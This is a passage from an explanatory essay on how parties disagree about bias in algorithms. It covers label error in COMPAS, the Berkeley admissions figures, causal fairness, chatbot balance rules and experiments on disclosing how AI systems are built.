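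ProPublica's figures show how this can happen. If COMPAS flagged the hidden reoffenders at the same rate as other white defendants with no new arrest, counting them as reoffenders would raise the false negative rate for white defendants from 48 to about 55 per cent, widening the gap with the 28 per cent rate for black defendants. If COMPAS instead flagged them at the same rate as white defendants whom the police did arrest again, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall from 23 to about 16 per cent, widening the gap with the 45 per cent rate for black defendants.

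Small errors in the data on who reoffended can overturn a finding of calibration. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration between the races, but researchers calculated that it could fail if 7 per cent of white defendants had reoffended undetected, whatever their scores. In a second test, 20 undetected reoffenders among more than 2,000 white defendants were enough if all 20 had a score of 8.

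Label errors can also make a fair system look biased. A risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overstate the risk for white offenders. If about 7 per cent of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, that alone could account for the apparent bias. The parties can use calculations like this to work out how much label error would change the conclusion about bias, but not how much error there is.

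### What more data can settle

If the parties disagree only about the estimate, more records will help. A random sample of 1,000 people from a group with a base rate of 50 per cent gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 people, the margin is about 0.3 points.

More records with the same label do not help settle a dispute about whether the label is accurate. Suppose the maker thinks that half of group A has the outcome and that the records are right. The critic thinks that 40 per cent have the outcome and that the police wrongly record another 10 per cent as having it. Both expect the next 100,000 records to show a rate of 50 per cent. By Bayes' rule, evidence should change someone's relative confidence in two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. These records are equally likely under both, so they give neither party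 a reason to change its mind. Similarly, another year with few recorded cases of voter impersonation would not persuade someone who believes that most impersonators are never caught that impersonation is rare.

The parties need evidence about which they would make different predictions. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses two US national surveys, one of crime victims and one of drug use, to estimate how often each type of crime leads to an arrest in each group. It then divides the number of arrests by that rate to estimate the number of offences. For example, 30 arrests at a rate of one per four offences imply 120 offences. The study found only modest bias in risk scores when it compared people with similar arrest records. According to the study, however, this comparison can make the scores look less biased than they are, because it treats arrest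 rates as equal across groups when they are not. A party who distrusts the surveys can reject the corrected figures too, but the surveys at least do not depend on whom the police chose to arrest.

More data can help with a dispute about the sample, but only if they come from the people the system will assess. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, whose developers used a sample of 452 Ohio defendants. Courts across the United States now use it. A defence lawyer in another state could accept every one of the Ohio records and still doubt that they describe her clients. A few thousand records from her own state might resolve her doubt, but another 100,000 from Ohio would not. Some of the missing records cannot exist, because when a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended if released.

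### When disagreement should shrink

Some well-known theorems appear to imply that reasonable people should come to agree about base rates. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. Each then receives different information and forms a new probability for the same event. He proved that if these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. This means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

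Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people begin by thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The first now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without knowing how many the other made, one exchange might not be enough, but they would reach agreement if they kept exchanging their revised probabilities.

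The proof averages each person's probability for the event over all the possibilities consistent with their common knowledge. The first person's probability is q₁ whatever private information she might have within those limits, so her average is also q₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is q₂. Because they share a prior, their averages must be equal, so q₁ = q₂. If they had different priors, the averages could differ and the proof would fail.

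A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may well have different priors about how the police behave. They may also doubt each other's sincerity, and Aumann's way of reaching common knowledge requires each person to trust what the other says. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in weighing evidence.

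David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 that applies even to people with different priors. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, their predictions about the rest of the stream will converge. They can still disagree about what the data mean. The maker and the critic, for example, already agree that half of group A will have a recorded outcome next year, but the theorem does not imply that they will ever agree about how many of those records are true.

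Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret data can prevent agreement. People who are unsure how reliable a source is use its data to judge both the source and the world. In the paper's example, finding radioactive residue at three sites in a country might look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere would make people doubt the instruments.

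In a version of their main example, a prosecutor and a lawyer want to know whether reoffending in a city is high or low. They read an endless series of reports, each saying "high" or "low". The prosecutor is almost certain that the reports are right 68 to 72 per cent of the time, and the lawyer is almost certain that the figure is 73 to 77 per cent. Each allows a tiny chance that the reports are worthless. The prosecutor starts with a probability of 2/3 that reoffending is high, and the lawyer with 1/3.

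Suppose that in the long run 70 per cent of the reports say "high". The prosecutor expected this figure if reoffending was high, so he becomes nearly certain that it is. The lawyer expected useful reports to say "high" either about 75 or about 25 per cent of the time, so she concludes that these are worthless and returns to her original 1/3. If the figure had been 75 per cent, she would have become nearly certain that reoffending was high, and he would have returned to 2/3. Whatever the figure, their probabilities end up at least about 1/3 apart. Each can foresee this gap, because each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not.

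Slight uncertainty prevents agreement only in some cases, depending on how much probability the parties give to surprising frequencies. Acemoglu and colleagues found that agreement survives in a standard version of their model if those probabilities fall off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if they fall off slowly. Even when agreement eventually fails, the parties' beliefs can stay close for long periods first.

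### Reconciling two forecasts

Parties with different priors can still make progress if they accept the same record of outcomes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes a procedure for reconciling two models that give different probabilities for the same people. Nobody can check a forecast that one defendant has a 70 per cent chance of reoffending, because he will either reoffend or not. But if a model gives 70 per cent to a large set of people, anyone with the records can check how many of them reoffended.

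The parties first choose how large a difference between forecasts matters, ε, and what share of people they are willing to leave in dispute, α. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Divide them into those for whom the first model's forecast is higher and those for whom the second model's is higher.
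3. In each set, compare each model's average forecast with the observed rate.
4. Pick the model and set for which the share of people in the set, multiplied by the square of the model's error, is largest. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone in the set by the amount of the error, so that their average matches the observed rate.

Suppose that the first model forecasts 0.7 and the second 0.4 for a fifth of defendants, and that they agree about everyone else. The observed rate among these defendants is 0.45. The first model is too high by 0.25 and the second too low by 0.05, so the procedure lowers the first model's forecasts to 0.45. The models now differ by only 0.05, so if the parties had set ε at 0.2, the procedure is finished.

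The corrected model is also more accurate. Before the correction, its mean squared error in this set was 0.45 × 0.3² + 0.55 × 0.7² = 0.31. Afterwards it is 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.2475. The error falls by 0.0625, which is the square of the 0.25 correction. Since the set contains a fifth of the population, the model's overall error falls by 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0125.

The procedure must end because every round lowers one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error cannot fall below zero. While the models disagree about a share α of people, one of the two sets must contain at least α/2 of the population. The models' average forecasts in that set differ by more than ε, so at least one of those averages must be wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting the largest error therefore lowers squared error by at least α/2 × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Rounding the corrections can shrink this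 reduction to αε²/16. With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.2, two models that each start with a squared error of 0.2 need at most 3,200 rounds.

In practice the procedure finishes much faster than its theoretical limits. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five datasets, including COMPAS, using pairs of models that were about equally accurate but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5 per cent of people. In 4,517 runs, the procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases.

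The researchers also tested what happens when one model is much worse for a minority. They replaced one model's forecasts for the second-largest racial group with random numbers and then reconciled it with the other model. Afterwards, the altered model was almost as accurate for that group as the better one. With more than two models, however, the order of reconciliation affected the final forecasts, so the parties might also need to agree on the order.

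Two models can agree and both be wrong. Roth and colleagues point out that the same weather records could come from a world where every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain, or from one where each day's weather was certain from the start. A forecast of 50 per cent would be wrong in the second world. The models also still disagree about a few people after the procedure. Roth and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could review these cases, or that the decision-maker could use whichever forecast is better for the person.

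The parties must accept the same recorded outcomes and the same way of sampling people, and they must be willing to change their models when the records contradict them. They do not need to share a prior or a theory of crime. Behzad and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as the truth in their tests, so the models in the COMPAS runs came to agree about arrests.

### Disputes a system could help to settle

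If the parties trust the records and the sampling, an AI system could help them settle a dispute about the rate by running this procedure. Its maker could also invite challenges from anyone. Roth and colleagues describe a model that comes with a fixed set of test data. A critic names a group for whom she thinks the forecasts are wrong, and the model changes if the group and the error are both large enough. One modest dataset can support a very large number of challenges, so this would suit a dispute in which critics keep proposing new groups.

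To settle a dispute about the sample, the parties need new records from a population they both consider relevant. If they can agree on how to draw those records, the same procedure applies. A sample that the maker chose alone would not answer the critic's objection.

When the parties dispute the label, the system can still find conclusions that do not depend on who is right. In the worked round, the critic might say that a fifth of the recorded outcomes were false, so the true rate was 0.36, not 0.45. The parties would disagree about the correct forecast but both accept that 0.7 was too high.

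The maker could do the same with a claim about fairness by recalculating it for every level of label error that either side considers plausible. In the two-group example, the claim that a flag is equally reliable in both groups fails if even a few of group A's recorded outcomes are false. The claim that group A has the higher false positive rate holds however many are false, as long as the errors fall evenly and group B's records are right. The maker and the critic could therefore agree that innocent people in group A are more likely to be flagged, but they would need evidence outside the arrest records to agree on how much more likely.

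## When the parties disagree about which facts are relevant

Two parties can accept every record in a dataset and still disagree about whether it shows bias, because they think different facts should count. For example, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared men and women within departments, because each department made its own decisions, and found that the apparent bias against women largely disappeared.

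### The Berkeley admissions figures

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
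| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

In the six departments combined, the men's admission rate was 15 percentage points higher than the women's. But women had the higher rate in four departments, and men led by only 3 or 4 points in the other two. About half of the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. Statisticians call it *Simpson's paradox* when splitting data into smaller groups makes a pattern disappear or reverse.

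One way to hold department constant is to average the departments' rates using the same weights for both sexes. When Freedman and colleagues weighted each department by its total number of applicants, the average was 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Without department A, both averages are about 33 per cent. The same records can therefore show a large advantage for men, a small one for women, or none.

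Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that someone can accept this explanation and still judge the outcome unfair, because of what shaped the women's choices. The admissions table would be the same whether women avoided department A because it had a record of treating them badly or because they preferred other subjects. In the first case, holding department constant would hide the effect of that treatment. In the second, anyone comparing the overall rates would blame the university for its applicants' preferences.

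Even if the choice of department was innocent, comparing men and women within departments can mislead. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) revives the statistician William Kruskal's objection that something unrecorded, such as skill, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose an engineering department deters all but the strongest women from applying, while its male applicants are half strong and half average. It admits 80 per cent of the strong men and 40 per cent of the average men, or 60 per cent of the men overall. It also admits 60 per cent of the women, so the rates are equal even though a strong woman has a worse chance than an equally strong man.

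Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such hidden causes. For each department, they take the share of all male applicants that it admitted and the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for rejections and add the two numbers. A total above 100 per cent would mean that sex affected the decisions, whatever the hidden causes were. No department came close, so they concluded that the question of fairness cannot be decided from the available data. With these application figures, the test could not have detected even blatant discrimination. Only 12 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women applied to department C, so if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman who applied there, its total would have been 44 per cent.

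### Controlling for too little or too much

Analysts *control for* a factor when they compare only people who are alike in that respect, or use a statistical model that does the equivalent. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes in choosing which factors to control for.

*Omitted-variable bias* arises when the analyst leaves out a legitimate factor. Suppose a bank's loan officers consider how reliably applicants have paid past debts, and that reliability differs on average between racial groups. If the analyst's data lack payment histories, the bank may appear to discriminate when it does not.

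*Included-variable bias* arises when the analyst controls for a factor through which the discrimination happens. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would compare applicants only with their neighbours and find no discrimination, although the lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate. A modern lender might reply that a postal code contains legitimate information about a loan, so leaving it out would also bias the analysis.

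The two sides in a lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions disagreed about which facts were relevant. The plaintiff's economist, Peter Arcidiacono, estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25 per cent chance of admission would have had a 36 per cent chance if he had been white and otherwise the same. Harvard's economist, David Card, argued that the disparity disappeared once the model included other factors, such as interview performance. To choose between the two models, a reader has to decide whether an interview score is a reason for admitting someone or a possible source of bias.

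Jung and colleagues showed how much the choice can matter, using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The researchers compared the odds of a frisk, meaning the chance of being frisked divided by the chance of not being frisked:

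| What the comparison holds constant | Odds for black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
| Nearly everything the police recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

A police department could cite the middle row to argue that the recorded facts explain most of the gap. But those facts include "furtive movements", which officers reported at different rates for different races and which were a poor guide to whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for furtive movements treats them as a good reason for a frisk.

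For the last row, the researchers used all the recorded facts to estimate each person's risk of carrying a weapon, then compared people with the same risk. The gap grew because an estimated 2.7 per cent of the white people whom officers stopped carried weapons, compared with 1.5 per cent of the black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people. Officers may also have noticed things they never wrote down, so the researchers supposed that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Under that assumption, officers were still more likely to frisk black and Hispanic people than white people at the same risk.

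### Choosing what to predict

The parties can also disagree about which outcome a system should predict. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. It scored each patient's risk by predicting the cost of their care. The algorithm looked fair by that standard, because care for black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

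Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the patients' illnesses instead. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on black patients because they had worse access to care, so a correct prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Of two people with equally serious diabetes, the one who can rarely get to a clinic will cost less and receive a lower score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

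The objection to this algorithm was that cost is the wrong thing to measure when the aim is to find people who need help. A critic could make this objection without doubting the cost records, whereas in the dispute over arrest records the critic thinks the label is wrong. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

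### Paths from group to decision

A *causal model* can make disagreements about relevance explicit. It lists the facts that may affect a decision, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a simple model of the Berkeley case, one path runs directly from an applicant's sex to the admission decision. Another runs through the applicant's choice of department. Someone who objects only to the direct path will compare men's and women's admission rates within each department, while someone who objects to both paths will compare the overall rates. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that blocking different paths identifies different kinds of discrimination.

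*Counterfactual fairness* applies this idea to individuals. A decision about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. An applicant's sex may have affected other things on her application, so changing the word "female" to "male" is not enough to check this. The analyst first infers her background characteristics from what is known about her. The analyst then changes her sex in the model, recalculates everything that depends on it, including her choice of department, and checks whether the decision changes.

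Bhadane and colleagues show that this definition requires men and women to have equal overall admission rates in the Berkeley case, so the university fails the test. A narrower version counts only the direct path as unfair. If there are no hidden common causes, it requires equal rates within each department, and Bickel's analysis found too little evidence to reject that hypothesis. The verdict depends on whether the path through department is legitimate, which the analyst has to decide before running the test.

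The parties may also disagree about which causal links exist. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a model in which country of origin affects both a person's religion and their chance of getting a work visa. Without further assumptions, data from a world where religion also affects the visa decision could look identical to data from a world where it does not. Experiments can sometimes help. A researcher could send doctors two patient profiles that differ only in whether the name is common among Chinese Americans or African Americans, and compare the treatments they recommend. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

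A more basic objection is that nobody can change a person's race and keep everything else the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) presents the view that imagining such a change treats race as little more than skin colour, when it is also a social position that affects much of a person's life. If so, there may be no clear answer to how a lender would have treated the same applicant if they were of a different race. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by tracing the effects of race through other facts. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes methods that correct for these effects "along unfair pathways", but users of these methods must decide for themselves which pathways are unfair.

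Courts sometimes decide for the parties which facts are relevant. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, note that American law may let an employer use a factor that is correlated with race if the business needs it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance. An analyst who controlled for diplomas would have hidden the disparity that the Court was asked to judge.

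### What should govern a chatbot's answer

People who ask a chatbot about a disputed question may disagree about what should determine how much of the answer each side gets. They might favour the weight of evidence, the number of people who hold each view, or equal space. Suppose 95 per cent of the scientists who study a claim accept it, but only 60 per cent of the public do, and the chatbot's answer has 20 sentences. If the scientists' opinions are a fair guide to the evidence, the three rules divide the answer as follows:

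| Rule | Sentences for the claim | Sentences against |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | 19 | 1 |
| Number of adherents | 12 | 8 |
| Equal space | 10 | 10 |

A chatbot could follow any of these rules regardless of which side gains, but each rule has critics. Allocating space by number of adherents gives more room to popular mistakes, and giving each side equal space requires someone to decide how many sides there are.

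The usual objection to giving each side equal space is that it creates *false balance*. Readers who see ten sentences on each side may conclude that the evidence is evenly divided, even if every sentence is true. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can score well on a political test while presenting false balance on settled questions.

Defenders of equal space can reply that somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and that the parties often disagree about exactly that. They can add that many questions are partly about values. Two people could agree that voter impersonation is rare and still disagree about how much inconvenience to voters is worth accepting to prevent it. Evidence can establish how many voters lack identification, but not how to weigh those voters against a fraudulent ballot.

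The objection is stronger for factual claims and the reply is stronger for value judgements, so a chatbot could present the evidence on impersonation in proportion to its strength, then give each side's best case on whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The parties might still disagree about which questions are factual and which are value judgements.

Goldfarb and colleagues ask experts with different perspectives to set the standards. When experts applied the standards for neutrality to AI-written answers about the news, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If experts disagree deeply, a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The score is good evidence that different people can apply the standards consistently, but it gives a critic who thinks the panel chose the wrong standards less reason to accept them.

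### Whether disclosure can justify the choice

These cases support an argument that disclosure can reveal a maker's choice of relevant facts but cannot justify it:

1. To judge whether a system is biased, people must decide which differences are good reasons for treating people differently.
2. That is a judgement about what ought to count.
3. Disclosure shows what the system does count and how much difference it makes.
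4. Facts about what a system counts do not establish, by themselves, what it ought to count.

In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) defend something close to the second premise. They call the legitimacy of a control variable a "normative determination" and compare it to the legal question of whether a practice that disadvantages one group has an objective justification. They also cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the rule "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone specifies which similarities matter.

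Better statistics do not remove the need for this judgement. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) uses the Berkeley figures to demonstrate a test that compares groups after holding a chosen factor constant. The apparent bias disappears when that factor is department, but the test's users have to choose the factor. Ferrara's method checks whether an opaque ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for legitimate features, which its users also have to specify.

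One could object to this argument that many disputes about relevance become partly factual once the parties ask what the decision is for. If police frisk people to find weapons, whether furtive movements are relevant depends on whether they predict weapons, and the New York records show that they do so poorly. If a diploma requirement is meant to find good workers, an employer can check whether people with diplomas do the job better. The maker of the health algorithm could agree with its critics because both wanted to find patients who needed help, and the data showed that cost was a poor guide to need.

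The reply shows that disclosure can help to justify a choice. Once the parties accept a purpose, facts about the system can show whether one of its inputs serves that purpose. The fourth premise still holds, because the justification also relies on the shared purpose, which the maker cannot establish by publishing data. An insurer that wanted only to forecast its spending, for example, could reasonably defend cost as the target.

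A decision may also have several purposes. Jung and colleagues considered whether police frisk low-risk people in high-crime neighbourhoods to deter crime. When they controlled for location as well as risk, the relative odds of a frisk fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people but stayed at about 2 for black people. So even someone who thought this kind of deterrence was legitimate could not use it to explain most of the gap.

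Parties who agree on the purpose may still have to choose how to summarise the results. Among low-risk people in New York, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than black people, but among high-risk people they frisked black people more often. Which group fared worse overall depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each level of risk.

In the Berkeley dispute, which figures are relevant depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to know whether admissions committees treated applicants fairly has reason to compare men and women within each department, and should also ask for data on the applicants' qualifications. Someone who wants to know whether women had the same access to graduate education as men has reason to use the overall rates, and should ask why so few women applied to departments A and B. These two people may agree on the facts, and both could be right.

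A chatbot can sometimes infer a user's purpose from the question. A user who asks how often voters impersonate someone else wants the evidence, while one who asks why people support identification laws wants the supporters' reasons. A user who asks which side would win a referendum needs to know how many people hold each view. But a user who asks only whether voters should have to show identification might want any of these, so the chatbot's maker has to choose what to put first.

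## What publishing the method does to an accusation of bias

A chatbot's maker can publish its choice of what the chatbot should put first. Publishing the choice cannot prove that it was right, but it might answer some accusations of bias. Which ones depends on what the maker publishes.

### What a maker can publish

| What the maker publishes | An accusation it could answer | What a critic could still say |
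|---|---|---|
| The rule that turns inputs into outputs | "It counts my race against me" | Another input, such as a postcode, stands in for race |
| The training data | "It learned from the other side's material" | Later training changed how the system uses that material |
| The written instructions | "You told it to favour them" | The system ignores its instructions, or picked up a slant in training |
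| The system's stated reasons | "It decided my case on improper grounds" | Those were not the real reasons |
| Test results | "It treats our side worse" | The maker chose the wrong test |

A rule is very informative if it is short enough to read. If a risk score adds two points for each past arrest and one point for being under 25, a defence lawyer can work out her client's score by hand and see that race is not an input. A chatbot has no such rule. The nearest equivalent is its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can detect a political slant just by reading them. A critic can learn more from the *system prompt*, the instructions that the model receives before the user's question.

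A developer can publish a great deal about its chatbot without addressing the accusation of bias. A supporter of voter identification laws may suspect that the chatbot learned its views from left-leaning newspapers. Publishing the system prompt would not show whether he is right, however fair its instructions were.

### The case for disclosure

Publishing the method can turn a vague accusation of bias into a specific one. Suppose the company publishes an instruction to give each side of a contested policy equal space and then add any relevant official statistics. The supporter of identification laws can object to the part about statistics, and the opponent to the part about equal space. The company can then defend or change either part. If the published instructions instead included an order to avoid criticising one party, critics could read it there rather than infer it from the chatbot's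 answers.

Secrecy can also lead critics to make false accusations. Northpointe did not publish the formula for COMPAS, so outsiders had to guess how it worked. In an abstract in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), researchers argue that ProPublica guessed wrong when it tested whether the scores depended on race. ProPublica assumed that age affected the score in a straight line. When the researchers removed a curved age effect instead, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

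Suppose, for example, that a score adds 4 points at age 20, 1 at 30 and none at 40, and that there are equal numbers of defendants of each age. The best-fitting straight line predicts about 3.7, 1.7 and −0.3 points, so the 20-year-olds score higher than predicted and the 30-year-olds score lower. If black defendants are more often 20 and white defendants more often 30, an analyst who adjusts for age with a straight line will find a gap between the races, even though the formula ignores race.

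A published formula would probably have prevented this accusation, but it would not have answered ProPublica's complaint about error rates, which is based on comparing the scores with later arrests and does not depend on how COMPAS calculates them.

Critics who want to run their own tests need access to the system more than they need documents about it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains a distinction that the US government now uses in its contracts. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights but not the training code or data, while the developer of a *fully open model* publishes all three. Critics can run either kind on their own computers, using questions the developer has never seen, and the developer cannot alter their copy. They can also question a closed chatbot, but they cannot be sure it will be the same system next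 week.

### Partisans who watched the same broadcast

People may keep objecting to a system's output after seeing everything relevant. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports an experiment with 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. All watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps and Israel's responsibility for it. They then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

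| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the coverage | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other, a pattern now known as the *hostile media effect*. Researchers have since found it in many other disputes.

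Vallone and his co-authors found two causes. The partisans disagreed about what the programmes contained, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references show. They also judged fairness by different standards. Someone who believes the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will think a balanced report is slanted. When the researchers adjusted statistically for what the students thought they had seen, the two groups still disagreed about whether the programmes were fair.

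A published transcript might correct a viewer who had miscounted the references. It would do little to persuade a viewer who thought there should have been many more favourable ones, and knowing more might even strengthen her objection. On both sides, the students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side. But they also tended to be more emotionally involved, so knowledge may not have been the cause.

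The experiment does not show whether the coverage was fair. One side may have been right that it was biased against them, but both cannot have been. The effect also seems to require strong feelings. After the 1980 US presidential election, Vallone and colleagues showed articles about the candidates to people who had supported Jimmy Carter or Ronald Reagan, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people still cared much about the election. Disclosure may therefore work better on people with a mild suspicion than on committed opponents.

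### Experiments with explanations and warnings

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports an early laboratory experiment that varied what participants learned about an algorithm for dividing goods among people. Making the algorithm's standards clear did not by itself lead participants to see it as fairer. Explaining the outcome sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their fairness ratings. Letting participants change the result consistently helped, partly because they discovered for themselves that no division was perfect.

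*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Participants seemed to prefer human judges more because they believed them to be accurate and thorough than because they were concerned about whether a party had a chance to speak.

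Neither study shows that an explanation will satisfy someone who has lost. Getting a favourable result can raise people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness more than being told that it is severely biased against some groups lowers them.

The most direct evidence about chatbots concerns accusations of bias, not answers to them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Before it began, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

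- One group received no information about bias.
- Another read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts.
- A third read that the training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The last also read about the political donations or statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the stronger warning, which included Altman. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively, with margins of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points. Without a warning, 34 per cent of people completely abandoned the belief, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the stronger warning. People who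 saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more.

Both partisan warnings disclosed only facts about the training data. Democrats read about its conservative material and Republicans about its left-leaning material, and members of both parties became more likely to think that the same model was biased against them. A true but selective disclosure can therefore create an accusation of bias, and a maker's opponents can choose which facts to disclose. By contrast, the general warning made no detectable difference to persuasion, which suggests that a company can admit its system may be biased without losing users' trust.

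DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one short conversation with a single model. They measured persuasion, and no group received evidence that the chatbot was neutral, so the experiment does not show whether such evidence would have undone the effect of a warning.

*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers in China in which a foreign or domestic AI system corrected misinformation about climate change, with or without disclosing evidence. The experiment also had a control group. This design makes it possible to compare the effect of showing evidence with the effect of the system's nationality. But evidence for a particular correction is different from an account of how a maker trained or instructed its system. None of these experiments gave opposed partisans a maker's full method and measured whether they withdrew an accusation of bias.

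### Disclosure as a condition of sale

The US government has made disclosure a condition of selling it *large language models*, the systems behind chatbots. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, told agencies how to apply it in a memorandum known as M-26-04. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles for the models that agencies buy:

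- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find them.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), lets vendors meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A vendor could cite the exception in the neutrality principle to argue that a slant is acceptable because users can read about it, much as readers of a partisan newspaper can allow for its politics. But the principle also requires the tool to be neutral, and disclosing a slant does not remove it.

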